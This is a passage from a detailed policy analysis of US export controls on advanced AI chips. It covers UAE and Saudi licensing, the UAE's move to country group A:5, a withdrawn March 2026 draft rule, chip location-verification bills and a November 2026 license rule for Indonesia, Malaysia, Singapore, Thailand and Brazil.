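Microsoft disclosed its licenses on November 3, 2025, and said it had already brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. The A100, a 2020 chip, has a TPP of about 5,000. If Microsoft counted by TPP, the September licenses covered about 300 million TPP, or the equivalent of 19,000 H100s.

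The November approvals were much bigger. Even at the B200's 36,000 TPP, which is lower than the GB300's, each company's 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP. G42 and Humain could each buy more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed their whole country until the end of 2027. The Commerce Department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the requirements.

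G42 waited six months for its approval, and US companies operating in the UAE got theirs first. Bloomberg reported that the first licenses under the agreement came only after the UAE had made plans to invest in the United States. So the administration apparently used licenses to hold the UAE to its promise, at least while it still had some to withhold.

### The UAE joins the closest partners

The BIS final rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10, 2026. It removes the UAE from the EAR's country groups D:4 and D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and puts it in A:5 with countries such as Germany and Japan.

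Most of BIS's reasons had little to do with chips. It cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during Operation Epic Fury (the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026), its trade with the United States, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. On diversion, BIS pointed to the UAE's export control system and to the BIS export control officer in the country, who works with the local authorities. It gave no figures for inspections or their findings.

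The change also had supporters outside government. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* argues that the old classification sent a mixed signal because the United States formally treated a close security partner like a serious diversion risk.

A:5 status lets exporters to the UAE use more license exceptions. The most valuable is Strategic Trade Authorization, but BIS restricted it to approved recipients in the UAE. It covers some military goods, commercial satellites and equipment for the oil and nuclear industries. The change in status also helps Emirati investors, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026), because it reduces the cases in which they must notify the US committee that reviews foreign investments.

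A:5 status by itself changed nothing for advanced chips, though it normally would have. In July 2026 the EAR still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips, but BIS enforced it only where the 2023 rule had already required a license. Under that policy, most Emirati buyers would have been free of the requirement after the UAE's move to A:5, as German buyers were.

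BIS prevented this in two ways. For 3A090.a chips, it announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide license requirement in the UAE. The requirement for the less powerful chips in 3A090.b depended on country groups, so BIS rewrote that paragraph to name the UAE. Press reports that the UAE could now get advanced computing hardware without a license were therefore too broad, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out.

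### Who can receive chips without a license

A shipment of advanced chips to the UAE is exempt from the license requirement only if Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR lists the ultimate consignee and every end user as approved for chips. The ultimate consignee is the party that receives the goods at their final destination, and an end user is a party that receives and ultimately uses them. Other parties, such as a distributor that buys and resells the goods, do not have to be listed. For example, Microsoft can order servers for its own data center through a Dubai distributor without the shipment needing a license. The shipment does need one if G42 takes delivery of servers that an unlisted bank will own and run, because the bank is an end user.

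The supplement has three categories:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned corporations do not count, nor do contractors or organizations that receive government grants.
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing subsidiary.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Government agencies and the US companies can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets the companies import security equipment such as thermal cameras for their data centers. G42 and Core42 are approved only for chips.

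The two Emirati companies' approval lasts 270 days and expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says they must become US companies by then or apply to stay on the list. It does not define a US company, so it is unclear whether G42 would have to move its headquarters, find an American owner or do something else. But the note in the supplement has no exception for a company that becomes a US company, so G42 would still need BIS to issue a notice.

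Supplement No. 8 sets no limit on how many chips a company it lists can order, whereas the November 2025 authorization stopped at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The supplement also requires no certification, inventory or customer list from companies that receive chips under it. BIS may have obtained such commitments privately, as it did in November, but outsiders cannot check whether the old reporting requirements still apply.

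A listing does not override Part 744 of the EAR, which requires licenses for dangerous uses and certain users. Exporters must also keep screening the parties and the end use, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). G42 would also need a license to sell its chips to an unlisted company in Dubai.

BIS said in the rule that it intended to look favorably on license applications for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE that involve MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor also chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon. MGX is the only unlisted company to receive such a promise.

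### How an unlisted Emirati company gets chips

Suppose a private hospital group in Dubai wants 1,000 H100s to train models on medical scans. The group has no Chinese owners and has never broken an export rule, but it is not in Supplement No. 8.

The hospital group's supplier can apply for an ordinary license, as it would have before July 2026, and may wait 90 days or more for an answer. BIS did not say in the July rule how it would judge applications for the UAE, apart from its remark on MGX, so the hospital group cannot know whether its country's promotion makes approval more likely.

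Alternatively, the group can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, a procedure that companies normally use to find out how BIS would apply its rules to them. Here the answer decides whether the company joins the list. The steps are:

1. The group sends BIS a request to be approved for chips, for Strategic Trade Authorization or for both.
2. Within 30 days, the Secretary of Commerce decides, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser.
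3. Within another five days, BIS tells the group the result and, if it is favorable, starts the process of adding the group to the supplement.

The exemption applies to entities listed in the supplement, so the group probably has to wait until BIS amends the supplement. The rule sets no deadline for that amendment. The rule also does not specify what happens if the Secretary misses the 30-day deadline, and it provides no appeal. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review license applications, have no stated role.

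BIS says it will weigh US national security and foreign policy interests case by case, and will consider the applicant's track record and ability to comply with the rules. It gives this standard in its discussion of Strategic Trade Authorization, but Mondaq's summary, *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, also applies it to chips, which seems right because one decision can cover both. The hospital group would presumably describe its owners, its security, its plans for the chips and any exports it has handled, but if it has never owned controlled goods, it has no track record to show. The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined" and says the benefits for some private companies in AI and space will probably be limited in the near term.

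A government department such as the health ministry could receive the same chips without a license, but a state-owned hospital company would have to apply for one, as a private company would.

The group could also rent computing time from Microsoft or G42 in Abu Dhabi. A customer that rents part of a data center does not receive any chips, so it is probably not an end user under the July rule, and the data center's owner would not need a license for that customer. This is less certain for a customer that rents most of a data center. In November 2026 BIS described a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power as its primary "remote end user", although BIS was interpreting a different provision.

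BIS expects the July rule to save exporters about 50 license applications a year, across all types of goods. It estimates that this will save 25 hours of work and $950. The paperwork is evidently a small burden, so the main benefit of a listing is that it removes the wait and the risk of refusal. These matter far more to a company that has to commit money to a building before it knows whether it will get the chips.

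### The UAE requirement after November 2026

A draft rule reported in March 2026 would have extended the Gulf model to other countries by requiring government assurances for large chip purchases but not small ones. On July 14, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

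The November 2026 interim final rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had still been enforcing in the UAE. Law firms disagree on how the rule affects Emirati buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a "new" license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes restored requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names the same five countries but not the UAE.

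These accounts can be reconciled. Since July the UAE has been in none of the D groups, so BIS could not cover it by restoring the requirements for those groups, and it is not one of the five added countries. To keep the license requirement for 3A090.a chips after the worldwide requirement ended, BIS had to write the UAE into the regulation separately, as Holland & Knight describe. The wording is new, but the effect is probably much the same, because an unlisted Emirati company already needed a license, both under D:4 and after July, and still needs one.

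In the UAE, the license exemption covers only eight US companies and their subsidiaries, while in the five added countries, companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can generally receive chips without a license if the exporter files reports. A US cloud company outside the eight, such as CoreWeave, could therefore equip its own data center in Malaysia more easily than one in Abu Dhabi, even though BIS considers Malaysia a diversion risk and has put the UAE among its closest partners.

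The November rule also requires a license to supply data centers that give companies from China and other restricted countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP. This control is in Part 744, which a listing in Supplement No. 8 does not override, so listed companies such as G42 cannot use their license-free chips to serve large Chinese customers without permission.

### What the Gulf governments want

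The UAE presents the arrangement as a partnership that makes the country a center for AI. According to the official announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus, US companies could use it to offer fast service to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. In this view, the UAE offers land, power, capital and a good location, and its security commitments show that it is a reliable ally.

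The Emirati press, which seldom criticizes government policy, welcomed the July rule in similar terms. Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* emphasized that the UAE was the first Arab country to receive A:5 status. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* reported that the change was expected to speed up projects in AI, energy, space and infrastructure. The headline of Combs (2026), *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership*, attributed the change to the military relationship.

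The Saudi crown prince made a more commercial argument in the Oval Office in November 2025. He said he was not inventing investment opportunities to please Trump. He said Saudi Arabia needed a great deal of computing power and would spend about $50 billion on chips in the near term. He evidently saw the purchases as part of what Saudi Arabia was offering, whereas US export law treats them as something Saudi Arabia needs permission for.

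### Whether the exchange protects the chips

The best argument for these arrangements is that a government can do things a company cannot. G42 can promise to keep its chips in Abu Dhabi, but only the UAE can make unauthorized resale a crime, search a warehouse or stop a shipment at Dubai's port. The UAE is a major trading hub, so help from its customs service could be more useful than another certification from a data center. The United States can also respond if the UAE does not keep its commitments. It can take companies off the supplement, let G42's approval lapse or, as BIS threatened in November 2026 for countries that tolerate evasion, downgrade the country's status.

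The investment might strengthen this leverage, because an Emirati fund with billions of dollars in American data centers has a lot to lose in a dispute with the US government. The investment also adds computing power in the United States, which addresses the complaint that Gulf data centers would draw AI development abroad.

But Emirati investment in American data centers doesn't show where the chips in Abu Dhabi are or who is using them. It could even make the security commitments harder to enforce, since the United States would also have something to lose. If BIS found that an Emirati company had diverted chips, it would have to decide whether to punish a country that was financing American data centers and helping against Iran. No such case is publicly known, so neither country's leverage over the other has been tested.

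David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that people exaggerated the danger of smuggling. He said that advanced chips come in server racks about eight feet tall that weigh two tons, and that it is easy to check that they are where they should be. This is a fair point about theft from a large, known data center, if inspectors can get in. But counting racks would not reveal a customer in another country who uses the chips over the internet.

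In May 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the Gulf deals potentially dangerous because nobody had made clear how Saudi Arabia and the UAE would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. The governments have good reasons to keep some details private, such as the security plans of particular buildings, but not the number of chips, the formula for matching investment or the consequences of a breach. Without this information, Congress cannot tell whether the UAE has kept its side of the agreement, and other governments do not know what they would have to offer for the same treatment.

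Another difficulty is that each government has to supervise a company chaired by one of its own senior officials. Sheikh Tahnoon, who is responsible for the UAE's national security, chairs G42, and Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's prime minister, chairs Humain. Both men can make their companies comply quickly if they want to, which is an advantage over a government that has to take a private company to court. But if a company's interests conflict with the promise to Washington, no independent Emirati or Saudi authority is likely to report the conflict. In practice the United States has to rely on its own officers and on what it learns from American suppliers.

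The named companies benefit most. G42 can order chips as soon as it has a customer, while an Emirati competitor has to wait for a license or for a decision by three senior US officials. Smaller companies will often find it easier to rent from G42 or one of the eight American companies than to buy chips themselves, which gives the named companies more business and a longer track record. BIS can defend a short list by arguing that ten companies are easier to watch than hundreds. However, it did not publish its criteria for choosing these ten, so a rejected applicant would have little to compare itself with.

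## The March 2026 draft rule: assurances from every buyer's government

The Gulf agreements involved two countries whose companies already needed licenses for advanced chips. In early March 2026, journalists reported on a leaked draft of a BIS rule that would have imposed similar requirements on buyers almost everywhere, including in close allies such as Germany and Japan. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, about a week after the first reports, so it never took effect.

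According to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the draft would have required US permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reports that the draft was 129 pages long and was BIS's sixth version. The Commerce Department had already sent it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that coordinates other agencies' review of new rules.

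### Conditions that grew with the order

The most detailed account came from Reuters, whose reporters saw a document setting out the proposal. As The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* carried it, the conditions depended on the size of the installation:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** The buyer's supplier could still need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, would have to monitor the chips, and the recipient would have to accept software that stopped them from being linked to others in a cluster.
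- **Up to 100,000 chips:** A foreign company would need its government to give assurances to the US government.
- **Up to 200,000 chips:** US export control officials might also visit.
- **200,000 chips or more:** Foreign countries might have to invest in US AI data centers or give security guarantees.

The draft did not change the controls on blacklisted countries such as Russia. It also did not cover model weights, which the Diffusion Rule had controlled.

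The software condition addressed a weakness in the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which relied on buyers to certify how many chips they had already bought. If several front companies each ordered 900 chips, software could in theory keep them from combining the chips into one large cluster. Because Nvidia sells its GB300 chips in racks that link 72 of them, the software presumably would have blocked only links to chips outside the installation. Reuters did not report how it would work or whether anyone had built it.

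Tom's Hardware describes the steps differently in two articles, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* and *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*.

| Size of order | Reuters, in The Indian Express | First article in Tom's Hardware | Second article in Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 | License possible; exemption with monitoring and software | Faster approval | Simpler process with limited exemptions |
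| About 1,000 to 200,000 | Government assurances up to 100,000; possible visits up to 200,000 | Authorization before the license application, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections | Authorization and a license, some disclosure of operations |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US data centers or security guarantees | Investment, and talks between governments on security assurances | Investment, possible inspections, perhaps security assurances |

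Most of these differences disappear if the conditions were cumulative. A buyer of 250,000 chips would then have faced requirements for assurances, inspections and investment, and the articles would differ only in which of these they mentioned at each step. Reuters also added details to its story over time. An early version, in The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, had the exemption for small installations but not the 100,000 and 200,000 thresholds.

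The accounts conflict on the condition for the largest orders. Reuters reported that it was investment or security guarantees, which suggests that a government could have offered guarantees instead of investing. According to the first Tom's Hardware article, both were required. Reuters' version is probably safer to rely on because its reporters had seen a document, but that document may not have matched the version under review.

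The trade press counts the steps in GB300s, so they represent more computing power than the chip counts suggest. Even at the B200's lower 36,000 TPP, 1,000 chips come to 36 million TPP, somewhat more than the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small buyers. At the same rate, 200,000 chips come to 7.2 billion TPP, more than the 5.06 billion that the Diffusion Rule would have let a national validated end user own in one country in 2027.

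None of the reports mentions a national cap. The draft might therefore have been better for a country like Poland than the Diffusion Rule, because one company's order would not have reduced what another could buy. The draft would also have ended the advantage Germany and Japan had over Poland.

### A German order for 60,000 chips

Suppose a German cloud company with no foreign parent wants 60,000 GB300s for a data center near Frankfurt. The order totals at least 2.16 billion TPP, equivalent to about 137,000 H100s.

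Under the Diffusion Rule, the supplier could have shipped the chips without a license once the company signed the certification for buyers in favored countries. The German government would not have been involved in the sale.

Under the leaked draft, the supplier would have needed a license and the company would have needed an assurance from the German government. If the first Tom's Hardware article is right, the company would also have had to get authorization from the Commerce Department before the license application, disclose its business activities, and perhaps admit US inspectors. The order was too small to trigger the investment condition. A Japanese company would have been in the same position.

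The reports do not say what the German government would have had to promise, or whether one general agreement would have covered all German buyers. A general agreement would have been a burden mainly at the start. A separate assurance for each large order would have let German officials, as well as American ones, delay or block a purchase. Germany would also have had trouble promising that chips would stay in the country, because goods move freely within the EU.

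An order above 200,000 chips would have raised the harder problem of investment. The UAE could promise matching investment because its leaders control large investment funds and chair the companies involved. The German government has no comparable fund and cannot order private companies to build data centers in Texas. Reuters' text refers to investment by foreign nations, but the headline in The Indian Express refers to foreign firms, so it is unclear whether the government or the buyer would have had to pay.

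Tom's Hardware argued that a dollar-for-dollar condition like the one in the UAE would double the price of the hardware. This overstates the cost, because the investor would own part of an American data center, which might earn a profit. But a company that could barely finance its own data center might not have been able to finance a second one.

None of this affected the German company, whose supplier could send all 60,000 chips to Frankfurt without a license both before the leak and after the withdrawal.

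### Security or bargaining power

The Commerce Department responded on X on March 5. It called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and said it would not bring the rule back. The department said its Middle East agreements had successfully advanced exports and that the government was discussing how to formalize that approach. The response confirmed the general idea of the draft, but not its thresholds.

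Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden who was by then at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help limit the diversion of chips to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought a worldwide license requirement was too broad and raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage in negotiations with allies.

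Khan's concern is plausible. The United States could offer Germany much less than it could offer the Gulf states, because German companies could already buy as many chips as they could afford. A worldwide requirement would have let Washington trade permission to buy chips for something else. The investment condition also fits this reading, since a German stake in an American data center would do nothing to stop someone from smuggling chips out of Frankfurt. Axios also reported that Trump sees chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries.

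The security argument for including allies was the same as for the Diffusion Rule, that smugglers can set up a front company in Munich as well as in Kuala Lumpur. But BIS could have learned about large orders by having exporters notify it, without asking the German government for assurances.

Reuters and Axios quoted no allied government, and there was little time for one to respond formally. In Axios, an industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0". The second Tom's Hardware article predicted that the rule would push longstanding allies to look for other suppliers, since loyalty would no longer get them better terms. It also acknowledged that they had no clear alternative to Nvidia for training new models, so most would probably have complied for a few years.

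### Why the Commerce Department withdrew it

White House officials distanced themselves from the draft almost immediately. One told Axios that it did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls or his policy of encouraging exports of American AI technology. Another called it a "very, very early set of ideas". But the draft was the sixth version and had left the Commerce Department, a step that requires Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature.

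The draft had appeared on the government's list of rules under review on February 26 as "AI Action Plan Implementation". Freifeld, who reported the withdrawal for Reuters, quotes a US official saying the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official told her that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security. *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the government's notice gave no reasons.

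On March 16, three days later, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology abroad. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the program as a separate policy, parallel to the BIS draft. That seems right, because the program helps companies sell chips but does not decide which sales need a license.

BIS never brought the draft back. By July the administration had given up on replacing the Diffusion Rule, and in November BIS extended the license requirement to five named countries instead of the whole world.

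### Location checks in the Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a different worldwide condition, based on evidence of where the chips are rather than a promise from the buyer's government. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before they went to any foreign country, including allies. License holders would also have had to report credible information that chips had moved, changed users or been tampered with.

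One way to do this is signal timing, which BIS had suggested in the Diffusion Rule. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which the chip's reply includes cryptographic proof of its identity. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. It could be in a data center in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, since an overloaded network can also cause it. The test also cannot identify a customer who is using the chip over the internet.

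Nvidia and other companies objected through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Chairman Brian Mast said that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

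The bill had become more flexible by June, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. Signal timing would satisfy it, but so would regular audits at the data center, or periodic attestations by a US company that kept secure control of the chips or by another company that the department considered reliable.

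The German company could therefore comply through audits without any assurance from the German government. Microsoft could probably attest to the chips in its own German data center, while a German competitor would first have to convince the department that it was reliable. The amendment also lets the department vary requirements by region and company, so it could set lighter ones for Germany than for a country with a higher risk of diversion.

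The amendment would still matter to foreign governments. The department could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and it would have to explain how the rules apply in countries with strict data or privacy laws. The amendment would not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the chips. It also calls for recommendations on easing export controls for countries whose chips carry the security mechanisms, so partners might eventually face looser controls. The Secretary could waive the requirements under certain conditions, including that they unduly burden US competitiveness.

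By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but was not law. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to put it in the final defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but the White House could still lobby for changes. On November 30, Nvidia had announced that companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Some companies in partner countries would therefore face location checks as a condition of buying from Nvidia even if Congress did not pass the bill.

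### Priority for US buyers

Under the GAIN AI Act, a company applying for a license to sell advanced chips to certain countries would have had to certify that US buyers had a right of first refusal. According to Mondaq, the company would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one.

The September 2025 text in the Congressional Record (2025) requires the certification for countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and other "countries of concern". Partner countries were not its target, and it deals with close partners in country groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 separately. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* puts the number of countries of concern at about two dozen, including China. A standalone version before the U.S. Congress also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered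 in one of these countries. For example, Nvidia would have to offer 10,000 chips to American buyers before selling them to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia, but not before selling them to an independent German company.

The Senate passed the measure in its defense bill in October 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the final bill. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which focuses on keeping the most advanced chips from China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described an updated version as a permanent ban, while Eastland reported a few days later that the ban would last at least 18 months. Both say it would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, but neither mentions a right of first refusal for US buyers.

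The AI OVERWATCH Act was also due to go into the December defense bill, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act would direct the administration to negotiate with key allies first and then impose controls on foreign companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML. Allies could influence the terms during those talks, but the United States would not need their consent.

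## The November 2026 license rule for five countries

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The Commerce Department settled on these five countries eight months after it withdrew its draft for worldwide licensing. The five governments do not have to sign anything, but how well they police chips now affects whether their companies can buy them.

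The requirement is part of an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The same rule restricts data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule. An interim final rule binds companies before the agency has considered public comments. Comments on this one are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS issued the rule, but according to a press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

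### What needs a license

Before the rule, a supplier could ship H100s to most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore without a BIS license. It now needs one for any export, reexport or transfer to or within the five countries. The requirement covers chips and servers under 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, along with their software and technology. *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), from the legal directory Legal 500, counts about 45 countries where advanced chips now need a license, up from about 40.

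The words "or within" matter most in Singapore, where many companies buy servers to resell them. A Singapore distributor that sells H100s to a Singapore bank needs a license even though the chips never leave the country. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies there, named these resellers among those affected, along with telecom companies, research institutes and government AI projects that want to own their chips.

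The rule has no exception for small orders. The Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception would have let one buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year, but BIS removed it along with the rest of that framework. A Malaysian university that wants eight H100s therefore appears to need a license. BIS allowed goods that previously needed no license and were already en route on November 19 to be delivered without one within 30 days.

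In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It gave this reason for all five together and cited no figures or cases.

There is outside evidence for the four Southeast Asian countries. Hendrichs told CNA that in most reported cases over the last two years, the chips or computing power that reached Chinese companies had passed through the region. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China.

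The import figures are weaker evidence than they look. The National Law Review explains that much of the demand came from Chinese companies that could not buy the chips but apparently could rent them in a neighboring country. A data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could raise Malaysia's imports by serving Chinese renters, without any chips going missing. Neither source explains why Brazil is on the list.

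### How a government's conduct affects a company's application

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case, with no initial presumption for or against the sale. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, reports that BIS will also consider each country's export control system and its cooperation with BIS.

The applicant controls neither of these. A Malaysian company can lock its server rooms, screen its customers and hire an auditor, but it cannot train Malaysian customs officers or decide whether the trade ministry answers a U.S. request. If the agencies think Thailand's controls are better than Malaysia's, two companies with identical owners, buildings and security plans, one in each country, could get different decisions.

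BIS can judge all of this itself, without a certificate from the Malaysian government. Malaysian law is public, and US officials know from experience whether Malaysian authorities share customs records and let them visit data centers. They might also look at how often Malaysia prosecutes people who resell chips illegally. BIS already counted it against an application if the host government prevented a check on the buyer. The new factors can also affect a company that no one has tried to visit.

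Malaysia could point to its own notification rule. The *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, from the trade ministry, MITI, explains how companies can tell whether a product is one of the AI chips covered by a 2025 directive. Anyone who exports these chips from Malaysia, or ships them through it, must notify the authorities 30 days in advance, which gives officials time to stop a suspicious shipment. The rule doesn't cover chips that stay in Johor under a hidden Chinese owner, and it depends on smugglers filing the notice or customs catching those who don't.

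This approach is quicker for the United States than negotiating. The Gulf agreements took months of talks, and the March draft would have required an assurance from every large buyer's government. Under the November rule, BIS can start judging applications immediately and change its view of a country whenever that country's conduct changes.

The license rule offers the five governments less than the Diffusion Rule, under which a country that gave adequate assurances could have had its cap doubled. Even if Malaysia now passed a strict law, hired inspectors and opened its data centers to US officials, BIS would not be committed to approving more licenses. Malaysia would also struggle to find out whether its efforts had counted, because BIS may decide a particular company's application for unrelated reasons.

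### The exemption for American companies

A shipment to the five countries needs no license if the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there. The recipient's place of registration does not matter, so a Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft qualifies. A Japanese company's subsidiary does not qualify, although the parent can import the same chips into Japan without a license.

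BIS gave no reason for the exemption in its summary. The likely reason is that US authorities can question an American parent company, demand its records and prosecute its managers, so they have less need to vet it beforehand. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones that has little to do with security. A Malaysian operator with an impeccable record has to wait for a license unless it sells itself to an American company, while an American competitor can order chips for a nearby data center without a license.

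The exemption may have a gap. For the UAE, BIS must have listed both the ultimate consignee and every end user. For the five countries, according to both Katten and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is enough for the ultimate consignee "or" the end user to be American. Read literally, this would let an American server company's Malaysian subsidiary receive chips without a license even if a Malaysian bank will use them. BIS probably did not intend that, since the bank could then avoid the license requirement by buying through such a subsidiary. A careful exporter would ask BIS before relying on this reading.

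An American subsidiary that later wants to sell its chips to a local company needs a license, because the rule also covers transfers within the country.

### The monthly report

The exemption holds only if someone reports the shipment to BIS, and that duty probably falls on whoever supplies the chips. Morrison Foerster names the exporter, reexporter or transferor, and A&O Shearman names the exporter. The body of Katten's article also names the exporter, although one of its takeaways names the American recipient instead. If the duty is the supplier's, Nvidia would report servers it ships directly to a US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, and a Singapore distributor would report any it delivers.

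The report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. A supplier that ships on December 1, 2026 has until January 4, 2027, but one that ships on November 30 must report the next day. Large suppliers will presumably prepare the report as they ship.

The reporting duty is in a new section of the EAR, § 743.10. Neither Katten nor A&O Shearman lists what the report must contain. BIS posts the instructions on its website under "Exclusion Note Submission" and warns that they may change, so suppliers have to check them before each filing. To be of much use, the reports would have to identify the chips, their number, the recipient and the building. BIS could then compare the reports with customs data or send an official to count the servers.

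BIS receives the report after the shipment, so it cannot use the report to stop a sale. If a supplier mistakes a front company for an American subsidiary, the chips may have been in Malaysia for a month before BIS sees the customer's name. A license application would have given BIS the name before the chips left. Still, the supplier has a strong reason to check who owns its customer, because if the customer is not American, the supplier has shipped without a required license.

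### Three buyers in Malaysia

Suppose three companies each order 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP, for data centers in Johor.

The first is the subsidiary of a US cloud company. Its supplier confirms that the ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, then ships the servers and files the report. The purchase takes about as long as it did before November. The supplier still has to ask who will use the data center, because the order exceeds 12 million TPP, and an order that large would require a license if it all went to Chinese customers.

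The second is a Malaysian telecom company with no foreign parent. Its supplier could have shipped without a license before November 19 but now has to apply for one. The agencies consider who owns the company and what it wants the chips for, as well as Malaysia's export controls and cooperation with BIS. The review can take 90 days or longer.

Even if the license is granted, the wait can be expensive. Hendrichs expects new projects to face "delays of months" and pointed out that a lender will hold back money if the borrower cannot say when the chips will arrive. The telecom company could rent computing time from the first buyer instead. That may be enough for a company that wants to train a customer-service model, but not for one that planned to become a cloud provider.

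The third buyer, registered in Malaysia, has a Chinese ultimate parent. The new rule hardly affects its purchases, which have required a license since 2023 wherever it operates. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, report that BIS took the unusual step of repeating this requirement in guidance on a Sunday, May 31, 2026, when companies were unsure which chip rules were still in force. BIS reviews these license applications with a presumption of denial, so it will probably refuse the supplier's.

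The November rule makes a difference if the third buyer asks the telecom company to order an extra 1,000 chips on its behalf. Previously, the supplier could have shipped those chips without BIS seeing the order. BIS now has an application to review and can ask why the telecom company suddenly needs twice as many chips, and a lie in the application is an offense. BIS will still catch the scheme only if the answer is unconvincing or an official later visits the building.

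### Adding countries, and the threatened penalties

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five but must consult either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Under the July rule on the UAE, by contrast, decisions to exempt a company from licensing involve both. BIS did not state in its summary how much diversion would put a country on the list or mention a way to get off it.

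BIS also announced that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and would consider several measures:

- import restrictions
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country under US export controls
- Entity List designations for foreign parties involved in evasion, which generally mean that exporters need a license to supply them
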